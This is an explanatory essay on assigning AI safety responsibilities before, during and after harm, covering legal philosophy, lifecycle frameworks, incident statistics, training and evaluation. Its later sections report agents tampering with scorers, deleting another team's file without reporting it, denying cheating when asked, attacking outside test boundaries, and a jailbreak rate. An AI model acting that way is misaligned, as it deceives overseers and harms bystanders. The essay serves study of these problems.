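# Which responsibilities AI safety practices cover before, during and after harm

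## What does it mean to be responsible before, during and after an act?

AI safety practices are what people do to reduce or repair the harm that AI systems cause. Some are technical, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Others are organisational or legal, such as monitoring a system in use, reporting its failures, insuring against damage, or suing the company that built it. Each practice involves a responsibility that some person or organisation owes to someone else. Some of these responsibilities apply before a system does anything, some while it runs, and some only after it has harmed somebody.

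A lorry driver can have all three kinds of responsibility in one working day. Before setting off, the driver has to be sober, licensed and reasonably sure that the brakes work. Someone who drives with bad brakes has failed in this responsibility even if they arrive safely. On the road, the driver has to keep watching, know what the lorry is doing and brake when a child steps out. If the lorry hits someone anyway, the driver may have to pay damages or face a penalty. In Great Britain, the driver also has to stop and give information under section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988. This duty applies when a vehicle's presence on a road leads to an accident that injures someone other than its driver, and fault is not part of that condition.

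A *before-the-act duty* is an obligation to take precautions before a system acts, whether or not harm follows. *Ongoing answerability* is the obligation, while a system runs, to know what it is doing, explain it to those entitled to ask, and step in. *After-harm liability* is the obligation to compensate or submit to a penalty once harm has occurred. The act needs to be named each time because "before" is otherwise unclear, and for the driver the act is the journey.

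| | Who owes it | To whom | What triggers it | What discharges it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before-the-act duty | Whoever takes on the activity | Anyone the activity could hurt | Taking on the activity | The precautions the role calls for, even if harm follows |
| Ongoing answerability | Whoever runs or supervises the system | The people it affects, and officials with a right to ask | The system starting to run | Watching, explaining and stepping in for as long as it runs |
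| After-harm liability | Whoever the law makes pay | The injured person, or the state in the case of a penalty | Harm, plus fault where the law requires it | Compensation or punishment |

A driver who takes every precaution can still owe an explanation, and sometimes money, after a crash. Whether that is fair depends on how the driver's obligations before and after the crash are related. Philosophers of law have done most of the research on this question.

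### Answering for a harm and being liable for it

The legal philosopher Antony Duff, in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* (2005), separates prospective from retrospective responsibility. Prospective responsibilities are what a person has to attend to before the event, in a role such as parent, teacher or citizen. Retrospective responsibilities are what others can call that person to answer for afterwards. Both kinds are owed to particular people. In Duff's example, a university teacher has to answer to students and colleagues for the teaching, but not for religious opinions. An AI company might likewise owe a regulator an explanation that it does not owe a competitor.

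*Answering for Crime* (Duff, 2007) starts from a further distinction between having to answer for something and being liable for it. Leverick's (2009) review of the book, *R.A. Duff, 'Answering for Crime'*, calls the distinction "simple but crucial". Duff's later article *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) illustrates it with a driver who tells you, "I drove into your parked car." The driver is answerable to you, in that you would expect an explanation before blaming anyone and could fairly object if the driver shrugged and walked off.

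Some explanations clear the driver of liability. If the driver swerved to miss a small boy, that is a justification, because hitting the car was the right thing to do. Swerving to miss a snail would not justify the damage. If the steering failed in a well-maintained vehicle, that is an excuse, because the damage was bad but not the driver's fault. For Duff, having to answer creates a presumption of liability, which a good answer defeats. Someone who says "It was Jones, not me" is denying any part in the damage, and so denying that they have anything to answer for. An AI company that produces its safety tests after an accident is offering an answer in Duff's sense, but if it argues that another firm's model did the damage, it is denying responsibility.

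Duff was writing about criminal law and set aside tort law, the branch of civil law under which injured people sue. Duff notes that civil cases may depend more on who should bear the cost of a harm, so a good explanation may count for less there. Within criminal law, *O Call Me Not to Justify the Wrong* (2012) rejects Duff's use of answerability to separate offences from defences, as inaccurate about the law and unappealing as an ideal. That objection is about how criminal courts should make that distinction, so it does little to weaken the point that explaining a harm and paying for it are separate obligations.

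In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener proposes that causing a harm is sufficient to make a person morally answerable for it if that person already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Contributing to the harm counts as causing it. In one of Kiener's examples, a self-driving car speeds up because its software misreads a brief gap in fog as clear road, and the owner has recently bought tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the resulting crash, but the software engineer and the owner each have to answer for all of it.

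This condition does not require fault. Kiener tests it on a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver caused the accident, and all drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting people, so the driver owes the child's family an answer. That answer can simply be that the driver took care and that what happened was beyond the driver's control. Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability*, using "strict" in the legal sense of not requiring fault.

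The argument for it builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The lorry driver took precautions so that nobody would get hurt, but someone died. Kiener argues that part of the next best thing is to face the family, and that a driver who dismissed the death as bad luck would show them disrespect.

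David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, disagrees, arguing that people answer for what reflects their judgment and that a faultless driver has no judgment to defend or revise. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) restate Kiener's reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*: even if the driver had no chance to respond to the reasons against hitting people at the moment of the accident, the driver could have responded to them earlier by taking precautions. This explains why it is fitting to ask the driver for an answer, but it less clearly shows that answering is obligatory and not merely decent. Kiener concedes that the overall case is an inference to the best explanation, not a conclusive argument. The dispute concerns only faultless harm; if the driver had skipped the brake check, Shoemaker would presumably want an answer too.

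### When nobody had a duty

Kiener's condition ties what people owe after a harm to what they owed before it. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so it leaves open whether someone without a prior duty has anything to answer for. Duff draws a stronger link. English law can convict the parents of a child who skips school, and Duff holds that a parent is responsible for the truancy "only insofar as" it was the parent's job to ensure attendance. A neighbour who saw the child at the shops had no such job and has nothing to explain, and if the parent had no such job either, no one would have to answer for the truancy.

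The same could happen with an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. If an agent causes a kind of harm that no person or company had an obligation to guard against, several people or companies may have contributed to it without any of them having to account for it. Kiener, who opposes the claim that AI creates responsibility gaps, assumes that everyone involved in developing and using AI shares an obligation to guard against the risks normally associated with the activity. That obligation may not cover the worst failures of a new system, because they may be ones that nobody associates with it yet.

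Responsibility may also include a duty to look for people who need help. Duff reads the parable of the Good Samaritan as implying that the Samaritan had to help the wounded man he came across but had no duty to search for others in need, though Duff adds that this view is now much more controversial. On that reading, a company that never checks what its system is doing never comes across a victim, and so never has a duty to help one. The duty to monitor the system therefore has to be separate from the duty to help, which is a good reason to treat the time when a system is running as its own stage.

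Strict liability looks like a counterexample to all this, since it makes people pay or face punishment even when they are not at fault. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* gives examples from English law. A person who causes polluting matter to enter protected water commits an offence even if they could not reasonably have known about it. A drunk man can be guilty of being found drunk on a highway even if police officers carried him there.

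Some strict liability rules still depend on a prior duty. The truant's parent can be convicted despite having told the child to go to school and punished the child for staying away, but the conviction presupposes that the parent was responsible for the child's attendance. It is harder to find such a duty in the drunk man's case, because he had no say in where the police put him. Duff thinks convicting him is unjust unless his own voluntary drinking led to his being there. Lawmakers can therefore attach liability to an event when nobody failed in a duty, and perhaps when nobody had a relevant one. This means a victim can be compensated even if no one had a duty, but may still not learn what precautions anyone took because, as Kiener points out, evidence of due diligence makes no difference under strict liability.

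Under British food law, once a prosecutor proves that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food, the shopkeeper has to answer for it, but can escape conviction by proving that they took all reasonable precautions. This makes answerability strict without making liability strict. Duff (2024), in *Strict Liability and Strict Responsibility*, argues that such rules can be just when it is reasonable to make the defendant disprove fault. It seems plausible that this condition holds for AI developers, since they have records of how they trained and tested a model, which the people it harms usually lack.

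### Answerability while a system is running

For Duff and Kiener, answerability mostly concerns harm that has already happened. Ongoing answerability begins earlier, when the system starts to run, and someone can owe an explanation even if nothing has gone wrong.

Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gives this wider usage some support. Buddeberg distinguishes three aspects of responsibility: authorship of an action together with liability for it, a duty of care for some task or area, and an obligation to justify one's conduct with good reasons. These aspects do not line up with the periods before, during and after an act. In particular, the obligation to justify covers both past and planned conduct and is owed to everyone whom that conduct affects or could affect, so it applies before any harm occurs.

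An example from Baum and colleagues shows what responsibility involves day to day. The head of a research group has an AI agent that sorts her mail, drafts replies and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Checking each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, so she sets its goals and limits in advance and specifies when it must hand a decision back to her. Later, she inspects the record and revises her instructions. Suppose the declined meetings have cut a student off from supervision without her noticing. The student can demand an answer while the agent is still at work, and the group head can then change how it behaves that same afternoon.

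Baum and colleagues class her supervision as prospective responsibility, which means fulfilling an obligation to guard against harm, and reserve "answerability" for what she owes the student. Ongoing answerability covers both watching and explaining, which philosophers have reason to keep apart. The justification for combining them is practical, since someone who has not watched a system is badly placed to explain or stop it. If harm does occur, explaining it still belongs to answerability, while compensation and punishment belong to liability.

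### The life of an AI model and the people around it

A general AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a large mathematical function that can write, program and answer questions across many subjects. Engineers *train* it by adjusting billions of numerical settings, called weights, until it predicts huge amounts of text well. They then train it further on examples and feedback so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. *Testing* overlaps with training and continues after it. Much of the testing consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives people to finish a task.

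Companies often put a model to *internal use*, such as research, coding or other staff work, before they release it to the public, and they may never release it. *Release* takes two main forms. The company can keep the model on its own computers and give customers access over the internet, so that it can still monitor, change or withdraw the service. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download, but then it cannot reliably recall the copies.

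Unlike the driver, who made one journey, a model can act at several points in this sequence. An agent with tools and an internet connection can affect other people's computers during a test or internal use, well before release. "Before the act" may therefore mean before a test run, before release or before a particular action, and precautions taken in time for release can be too late to prevent harm during a test.

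The *developer* trains the model, the *deployer* puts it into use in a product or an organisation, and the *user* gives it tasks. A *bystander* is anyone the model affects who did not choose to use it. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a developer that runs its own model internally is also the deployer, and its staff are the users. In the research group, the head is both deployer and user, and the student is a bystander.

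*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) treats AI systems as unable to hold legal or moral duties, because no legal system recognises them as persons and, in the paper's view, they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. An AI system can have tasks, but the duties fall on people and institutions. The paper adds that a duty should be one its holder can carry out. For example, a person expected to take over a self-driving vehicle instantly may be unable to do so.

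Baum and colleagues divide the work between developer and deployer along similar lines. The developer (they use the European Union's term, "provider") must supply a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must assign someone competent to oversee it. The group head is at fault if she gave careless instructions, but the provider has to answer if her instructions were sensible and the software failed to hold the agent to them. The student is entitled to an answer in either case, but Baum and colleagues note that people in the student's position also need recognised standing and the resources to press a complaint, which a well-designed system does not by itself provide.

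## How can a safety practice be assigned to a stage?

Road-safety researchers sorted precautions by time decades before anyone did so for AI. In *The Precrash, Crash, and Postcrash Parts of the Highway Safety Program*, the American physician William Haddon (1968) divided highway safety into three phases. The precrash phase covers the driver's condition, the road and the vehicle. The crash phase covers the design of vehicles and highways for a collision, and the postcrash phase covers ambulances, first aid and hospitals. Haddon later combined these phases with three sets of factors in a grid that injury researchers call the Haddon matrix.

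| | People | Vehicles and equipment | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Sobriety, attitudes to risk | Brakes, lights | Speed limits, road layout |
| During the crash | Wearing a seat belt | Seat belts, protective bodywork | Roadside objects that soften an impact |
| After the crash | First-aid skills | Low fire risk, easy access to the occupants | Rescue services, clear roads |

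The purpose was to reduce injuries, including from crashes that no one could prevent. In *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, Baker and Haddon (1974) complained that the old idea of "accident prevention" ignored the many ways to make injuries rarer or milder even when a collision is unavoidable.

A safety practice can sensibly be assigned to the stage where it takes effect. A factory fits a seat belt years before a crash and the driver fastens it before setting off, but the belt belongs in the "during" stage because it holds the driver in place in the collision. Working out who failed in a duty depends instead on when each party should have acted. If the manufacturer left out the belt, or the driver never fastened it, the failure came before the crash.

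*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to AI. It describes a causal chain in which a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to further damage. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a model to write phishing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away access to its files. The initial harm is the theft of sensitive information. Further damage follows if a foreign state buys the information and copies a weapon.

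Three kinds of intervention apply once the capability has spread. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or more expensive, for example by hiding the contact details of staff. *Defence* assumes the use will happen and tries to stop the initial harm, for example by training staff to recognise phishing. *Remedy* assumes the initial harm will happen and limits its later effects, for example by keeping false documents on the manufacturer's servers to mislead whoever buys the stolen files.

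Bernardi and colleagues designed this scheme for a world with so many AI developers that controlling what each one builds is no longer enough. They therefore treat training and release decisions separately, as "capability-modifying" interventions, so avoidance, defence and remedy leave out many of a developer's responsibilities before release. The scheme also sorts practices by their effect, as Haddon's does, so the false documents count as a remedy even though the manufacturer has to plant them before the theft.

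The AI Risk Repository, a database led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), classifies risks rather than safeguards. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents, partly because people were using terms for risks inconsistently. They label each risk as occurring before deployment or after it, with a third label for risks that span both periods or have no stated time. They concede that this is a simplification, since developers now deploy, monitor, retrain and update their models in repeated cycles. It is also unclear whether a model counts as deployed when a company's staff use it every day, months before the public can.

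### Choosing a date

A safety practice can have at least three dates: when someone sets it up, when it operates and when it has its effect. For liability, these dates can be years apart. A legislature passes a rule, a court applies it after someone is hurt, and a company that fears a lawsuit may have changed its product long before the case. Bernardi and colleagues make the same point about penalties, which seem to come late in the causal chain but deter at the point of avoidance.

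An incident report can also belong to more than one stage, because a company writes it after one incident but it may help others prevent the next. Bernardi and colleagues list shared incident reporting as a remedy in their example of people losing control to AI decision-makers. They say it could help institutions piece together scattered patterns of failure. That seems at least as useful for preventing later failures as for repairing the first.

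The date of operation is the most useful for assigning responsibility, because it is when a particular person has to do something and others can check whether they did it. Almost every practice has to be set up beforehand, including courts and ambulance services, so sorting by setup date would put nearly everything in the stage before harm. The date of effect is often a guess. For example, no one can be sure in advance that the threat of a fine will change what a company does.

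Four questions are enough to place most practices:

1. Which act is meant?
2. When does the practice operate relative to that act?
3. Who owes it to whom?
4. What does it oblige anyone to do?

Whether a safety practice comes before, during or after an act depends on which act is meant. For example, a test of whether a model can break into computer networks comes before the act if the act is the model's public release, but during it if the act is the test run.

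The other two questions are for checking whether there is any responsibility to assign. A company may run a test that no law or contract requires. It can drop the test without penalty, even though people the model could hurt might still have a moral claim to it. The fourth question also helps with practices that sound protective but require nothing specific. For example, a company can announce a "safety-first culture" without requiring anyone to do anything differently.

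Under this test, compensation is an after-harm practice, because the legally liable party owes the injured person money for the act that caused the damage, and the payment comes after the harm. Whether the prospect of paying made anyone more careful beforehand is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

### An activity log

An activity log records what an AI agent does, such as which tools it uses and which messages it sends. Bernardi and colleagues mention logging as one way to gather information about agents after deployment. A log is harder to assign to a stage than compensation because people work on it at several times. In the example from Baum and colleagues, an agent declines meetings for the head of a research group. The act here can be the agent's refusal of one student's request.

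The company that provides the agent designs the log before the refusal, deciding what to record and how long to keep it. It owes the group head a log she can use. If each entry shows only that the agent declined a meeting, without a name or a reason, she cannot tell that the agent keeps turning away the same student.

The software writes the log during the act. This happens automatically, so no one has yet done anything for the student.

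Reading the log comes after the refusal, but not necessarily after serious harm. If the group head checks it on Friday while the agent is still running, she meets her ongoing answerability to the student and can correct the agent's instructions. The check is also a precaution against any refusal the following week. If a lawyer is the first to read the log, after the student has lost a term of supervision, the log is evidence about liability.

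Even a complete and accurate log does not help the student if nobody has to read it. In that case, the provider has met its obligation to supply a record, and the failure is that no one is obliged to use it.

The group head cannot check every item in the log, but might be able to check every refusal to a student, or respond whenever the software flags a second refusal to the same person. Whoever has this duty also needs the power to change or stop the agent, because otherwise they could see a problem but not stop it.

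### What the frameworks propose

Governments, standards bodies and researchers have published many lists of things that AI companies should do. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 such frameworks dated 2023 to 2025. A mitigation is an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. People did the final extraction because language models had sometimes invented, merged or left out items. The table shows how many mitigations are of each type and how many frameworks include that type.

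| Category | Type of mitigation | Mitigations | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | All | 248 | 13 |
| | Board structure and oversight | 35 | 8 |
| | Risk management | 125 | 13 |
| | Conflict of interest protections | 8 | 3 |
| | Whistleblower reporting and protection | 10 | 7 |
| | Safety decision frameworks | 31 | 11 |
| | Environmental impact management | 11 | 5 |
| | Societal impact assessment | 28 | 7 |
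| Technical and security | All | 101 | 12 |
| | Model and infrastructure security | 32 | 11 |
| | Model alignment | 9 | 5 |
| | Model safety engineering | 38 | 7 |
| | Content safety controls | 22 | 6 |
| Operational process | All | 295 | 13 |
| | Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| | Data governance | 57 | 7 |
| | Access management | 23 | 7 |
| | Staged deployment | 8 | 5 |
| | Post-deployment monitoring | 50 | 9 |
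| | Incident response and recovery | 30 | 9 |
| Transparency and accountability | All | 171 | 13 |
| | System documentation | 37 | 10 |
| | Risk disclosure | 44 | 11 |
| | Incident reporting | 30 | 11 |
| | Governance disclosure | 24 | 9 |
| | Third-party system access | 19 | 7 |
| | User rights and recourse | 19 | 5 |
| Unclassified | | 16 | 8 |

(The six types under transparency and accountability add up to 173, two more than the total that Saeri and colleagues give.)

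Saeri and colleagues tried sorting mitigations by a system's life cycle, by actor and by risk, among other schemes, and their final categories mix several of these. Only four of the 23 types have names that indicate timing. Staged deployment and post-deployment monitoring refer to deployment, while incident response and incident reporting refer to an incident. These four types contain 118 mitigations, about 14% of the total.

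Most of the other types could include practices from more than one stage. Testing and auditing, for example, covers both evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which companies usually run before release, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws and can continue for years after release. The table therefore cannot give reliable totals for before, during and after an act. To get them, someone would have to apply the four questions to each of the 831 entries.

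The frameworks appear to offer less to people who have already been harmed. Incident response mainly contains the damage and restores safe operation, and incident reporting passes on information. User rights and recourse comes closest to helping these people, since it includes appeals and "remediation protocols", but it accounts for only 19 mitigations in five frameworks. Neither liability nor insurance appears in the 23 types, their examples or the 16 unclassified items, though another entry in the database might mention them.

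This absence is probably due to who the frameworks are written for. Saeri and colleagues say that the documents concentrate on organisations that develop or deploy the most capable systems, and give less attention to regulators, purchasers, users and affected communities. A guide for developers may not need to explain what a court or an insurer should do. The absence therefore doesn't show that liability and insurance are unimportant to AI safety, or that people in the field have ignored them. Bernardi and colleagues, for instance, list compensation schemes as a remedy for cyberattacks.

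The counts also depend heavily on how finely each framework divides its advice. One document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology contains 203 of the mitigations and one from the UK government contains 170, together 45% of the total. The number of frameworks that include a practice depends less on this. Testing and auditing has more than four times as many mitigations as incident reporting, but it appears in 12 frameworks and incident reporting appears in 11.

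Both numbers are better evidence of which practices the writers of these frameworks thought to include than of what companies do. For example, only nine mitigations concern model alignment, even though that type includes training on human feedback, which is standard practice for chatbots. Saeri and colleagues caution that how often a mitigation appears may not reflect how important or widely adopted it is, and they did not assess effectiveness or cost.

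### Are incidents inside laboratories simply not seen?

Slattery and colleagues place 13% of risks before deployment and 62% after it. The other 25% span both periods or have no clear date. Laws and policies seem to have a similar emphasis. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *ai lifecycle stages* page, governance documents mention risks most often in connection with deployment, operation and monitoring.

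This is compatible with the large number of proposals for testing, because developers test models before release largely to prevent harm afterwards. A safeguard will often be applied at a different stage from the one where the risk occurs. But Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to risks after deployment could obscure threats from development.

Reported incidents are even more concentrated after deployment. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident overview* places only 2% of them before deployment. The reports come from the AI Incident Database, which relies on voluntary submissions from experts and the public, and a language model assigns the labels.

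Part of the difference between 13% and 2% arises because one figure counts incidents and the other counts entries in a list of risks. The most common purpose of the AI systems in the incident data is making deepfake videos, and fraud, scams and manipulation make up most of the largest category of incidents. A thousand scams that use fake videos could be a thousand incidents but might need only one entry in a list of risks. Most such scams also depend on tools already available to the public, so they increase the post-deployment share.

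Mislabelling might also explain some of the gap. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study in which eight language models and two expert reviewers classified the same ten incidents. On the part of the classification that includes timing, every model agreed with the experts' final labels more often than the experts had initially agreed with each other.

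That is reassuring about the labels in general, but less so about the 2%, because the pilot may never have tested the pre-deployment label. If 2% of incidents occur before deployment, a random sample of ten has about an 18% chance of including at least one. This calculation is rough because the researchers chose their ten by type of risk, not at random.

A bigger problem is that incidents before deployment may be less likely to reach the database. Of every 100 reported incidents, two happen before deployment and 98 after. If incidents after deployment are ten times as likely to reach the database, the true ratio is 20 to 98, and about 17% of all incidents happen before deployment. If they are fifty times as likely, the true share is about half. This multiple can't be estimated from the database.

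There are good reasons to think it is well above one. Someone who loses money to a scam usually finds out and can tell a journalist or the police, whereas a test that goes wrong inside a company may have no outside witnesses. OpenAI's test agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, before any release, but a model that crosses a boundary within its developer's own network leaves no outside victim to report it, and a near miss may leave no victim at all. The database therefore seems likely to miss many incidents inside laboratories, so the 2% figure is weak evidence that they are rare.

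## What do training and testing settle before a model acts?

Much of what a developer can do to prevent harm happens before anyone outside the laboratory uses the model. Training shapes how the model tends to behave, and testing provides evidence about what it can do and whether the training worked. Both duties come before the act if the act is public release, but they can come too late to prevent harm during a test run or internal use.

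### Writing down how a model should behave

Developers need a target to train towards. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes its target as the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it did this because more capable models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the people those actions affect. As written, the Spec therefore covers bystanders as well as users.

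When instructions conflict, OpenAI's models should follow a chain of command. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, companies that build products on the models give instructions within them, and users direct the work subject to both. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. If they did, OpenAI would be training them to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society. The chain of command also makes it easier to assign responsibility. AI systems can't hold duties, so it helps if people make the main choices and others can ask them why.

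Some of the new rules concern harm to outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. It should also not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, finds it odd that the first rule mentions only side effects, since the direct effects would be just as real.

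OpenAI also moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level of the chain of command to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets this, though it may make little practical difference given what users could already authorise. The change is still a concern for bystanders, because the user who waives the precaution may not be the person harmed.

A written rule has no effect on a model until engineers build it into training. Typically, they use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times, people or other models score the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) borrows a comparison from the sociologist Bruno Latour, in which a speed bump is an engineer's instruction to slow down that keeps working after the engineer has left.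 Training similarly lets absent people keep influencing what a model does. But Singhal adds that training transforms the judgments that go into it, and sometimes produces behaviour none of those people anticipated.

The instructions may be unclear in the first place. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a reader or a model what to do in hard cases. OpenAI also concedes that its current models do not fully meet the updated Spec and says it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

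A developer can meet part of its duty of care by deciding how a model should behave, training it competently and checking the result. Similarly, a driver who checks the brakes has taken a proper precaution even though brakes can fail. But the developer can't treat the training as proof of how the model will behave.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards from the first training run to public release. According to a detailed summary in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI does not think it can yet prevent harm during research through *alignment* alone, that is, by getting the model to behave as its developers intend. If that is right, reasonable care during research also requires containment and monitoring, and a developer that skipped them would be at fault however good its training was.

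### When training rewards the wrong thing

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, which is not always what the developer wanted. Suppose a model earns a reward when its program passes automatic checks. It can write a correct program or alter the checks so that any program passes. If altering the checks works during training, the model becomes more likely to do it again. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

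In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests, including one for cheating by AI agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

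InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took the seven best places. The table gives some of the rates from Gray Swan and InternetUA.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
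| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

One of the two Google DeepMind models cheated almost eight times as often as the other. This suggests that a company's general principles are a poor guide to how any particular model behaves, so someone has to test each one.

An average can also hide large differences between scenarios. Gray Swan would get a rate of 0.8% if an agent never cheated in 24 of the scenarios but cheated in one run out of five in the other. For a customer whose work resembled that one scenario, the agent would be much less reliable than the average suggests. The rates also depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting how often an agent will cheat in a real workplace.

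Cheating in training may also lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Asking a model whether it cheated is not much of a safeguard. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

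Training can also make a model too persistent. An agent that gives up on a task usually gets no reward, so training teaches it to try another approach. This is useful when a link is broken but harmful when the obstacle is a deliberate restriction. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that persistence gave a model it had trained for long tasks more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new evaluations from these failures, improved the training, and added monitoring that covers whole sequences of actions.

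This response was reasonable and came before any public release. But the better evaluations came too late to be a precaution for the staff already using the model and anyone its actions could affect.

Developers can train against cheating partly because testers can define and count it. They can reward a model for leaving a scoring program alone and then check whether it cheats less often. This is much harder for "human agency" or "care", where people may disagree about what counts as a failure. OpenAI says that the Spec includes commitments that go beyond directly measurable behaviour, such as what it intends its training to achieve, and nobody can check those by counting bad answers.

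Some harmful failures look like normal work. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) gives the example of people who come to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants because it is fluent and usually right. This can happen without any single answer being shocking. A developer could therefore reduce every failure on its list and still leave users worse at noticing mistakes.

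Training a model against a test can make the failure it measures harder to detect. A model that loses reward whenever a test catches it cheating might stop cheating, or it might cheat in ways the test doesn't catch. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This helps, but a model could still have learned to avoid only the kinds of cheating that similar tests usually detect.

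### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A *capability test* measures what a model can do at its best, while a *tendency test* measures what it does when nobody has told it to misbehave. A model may be able to cause harm but have no tendency to do so, so someone deciding whether to deploy it would want both results.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is an example of a capability test. The institute built a *cyber range*, a practice network for attacks, modelled on a company's systems. It had put the design through a security review and had not planted a way in. The test measured whether a model could find and exploit a route by itself. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and the earlier GPT-5.6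 Sol failed every time.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and cautions that the results do not show how the models would perform with safeguards on, as in public use. Switching them off is sensible in a capability test, which is meant to measure how much ability the safeguards have to restrain. Success is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a better prompt or more computing power might have worked.

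AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a tendency test from before the model's public release. AISI gave the model a cybersecurity exercise and watched whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. AISI was most interested in *supply-chain attacks*, in which someone tampers with software that the real target depends on. Other language models simulated the whole scenario, so no action reached a real system. AISI again turned off the classifiers that would normally block such activity. GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

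One attack in such a test shows that the model sometimes behaves this way, but a test with no attacks is harder to interpret. If a tester sees no attacks in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that did the same kind of task a million times would attack about 30,000 times. To rule out rare behaviour, testers need either a very large number of runs or a good way to search for the situations that provoke it.

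Tests of safeguards need similar care. Gray Swan reports that 1.4% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons break through GPT-6.2 Astra's defences. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, someone who made 50 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice attempts are not independent, and a company might notice and ban someone who kept trying, so the safeguard depends partly on what the company does after release.

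#### When a model says that it is in a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they appear to be in a test, which makes the results of a tendency test harder to interpret. A model may behave well because it has picked up signs of being watched, in which case the test understates the danger. It may also attack a simulated company because it is treating the exercise as a game in which nobody can get hurt, and the test could then overstate the danger.

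Throwing out the runs in which the model mentions testing doesn't solve this. The remaining runs may involve easier or more realistic tasks, which would make them an unfair sample. A model's behaviour can also depend on signs of testing that it never mentions, and a model that does mention testing might have done the same thing anyway.

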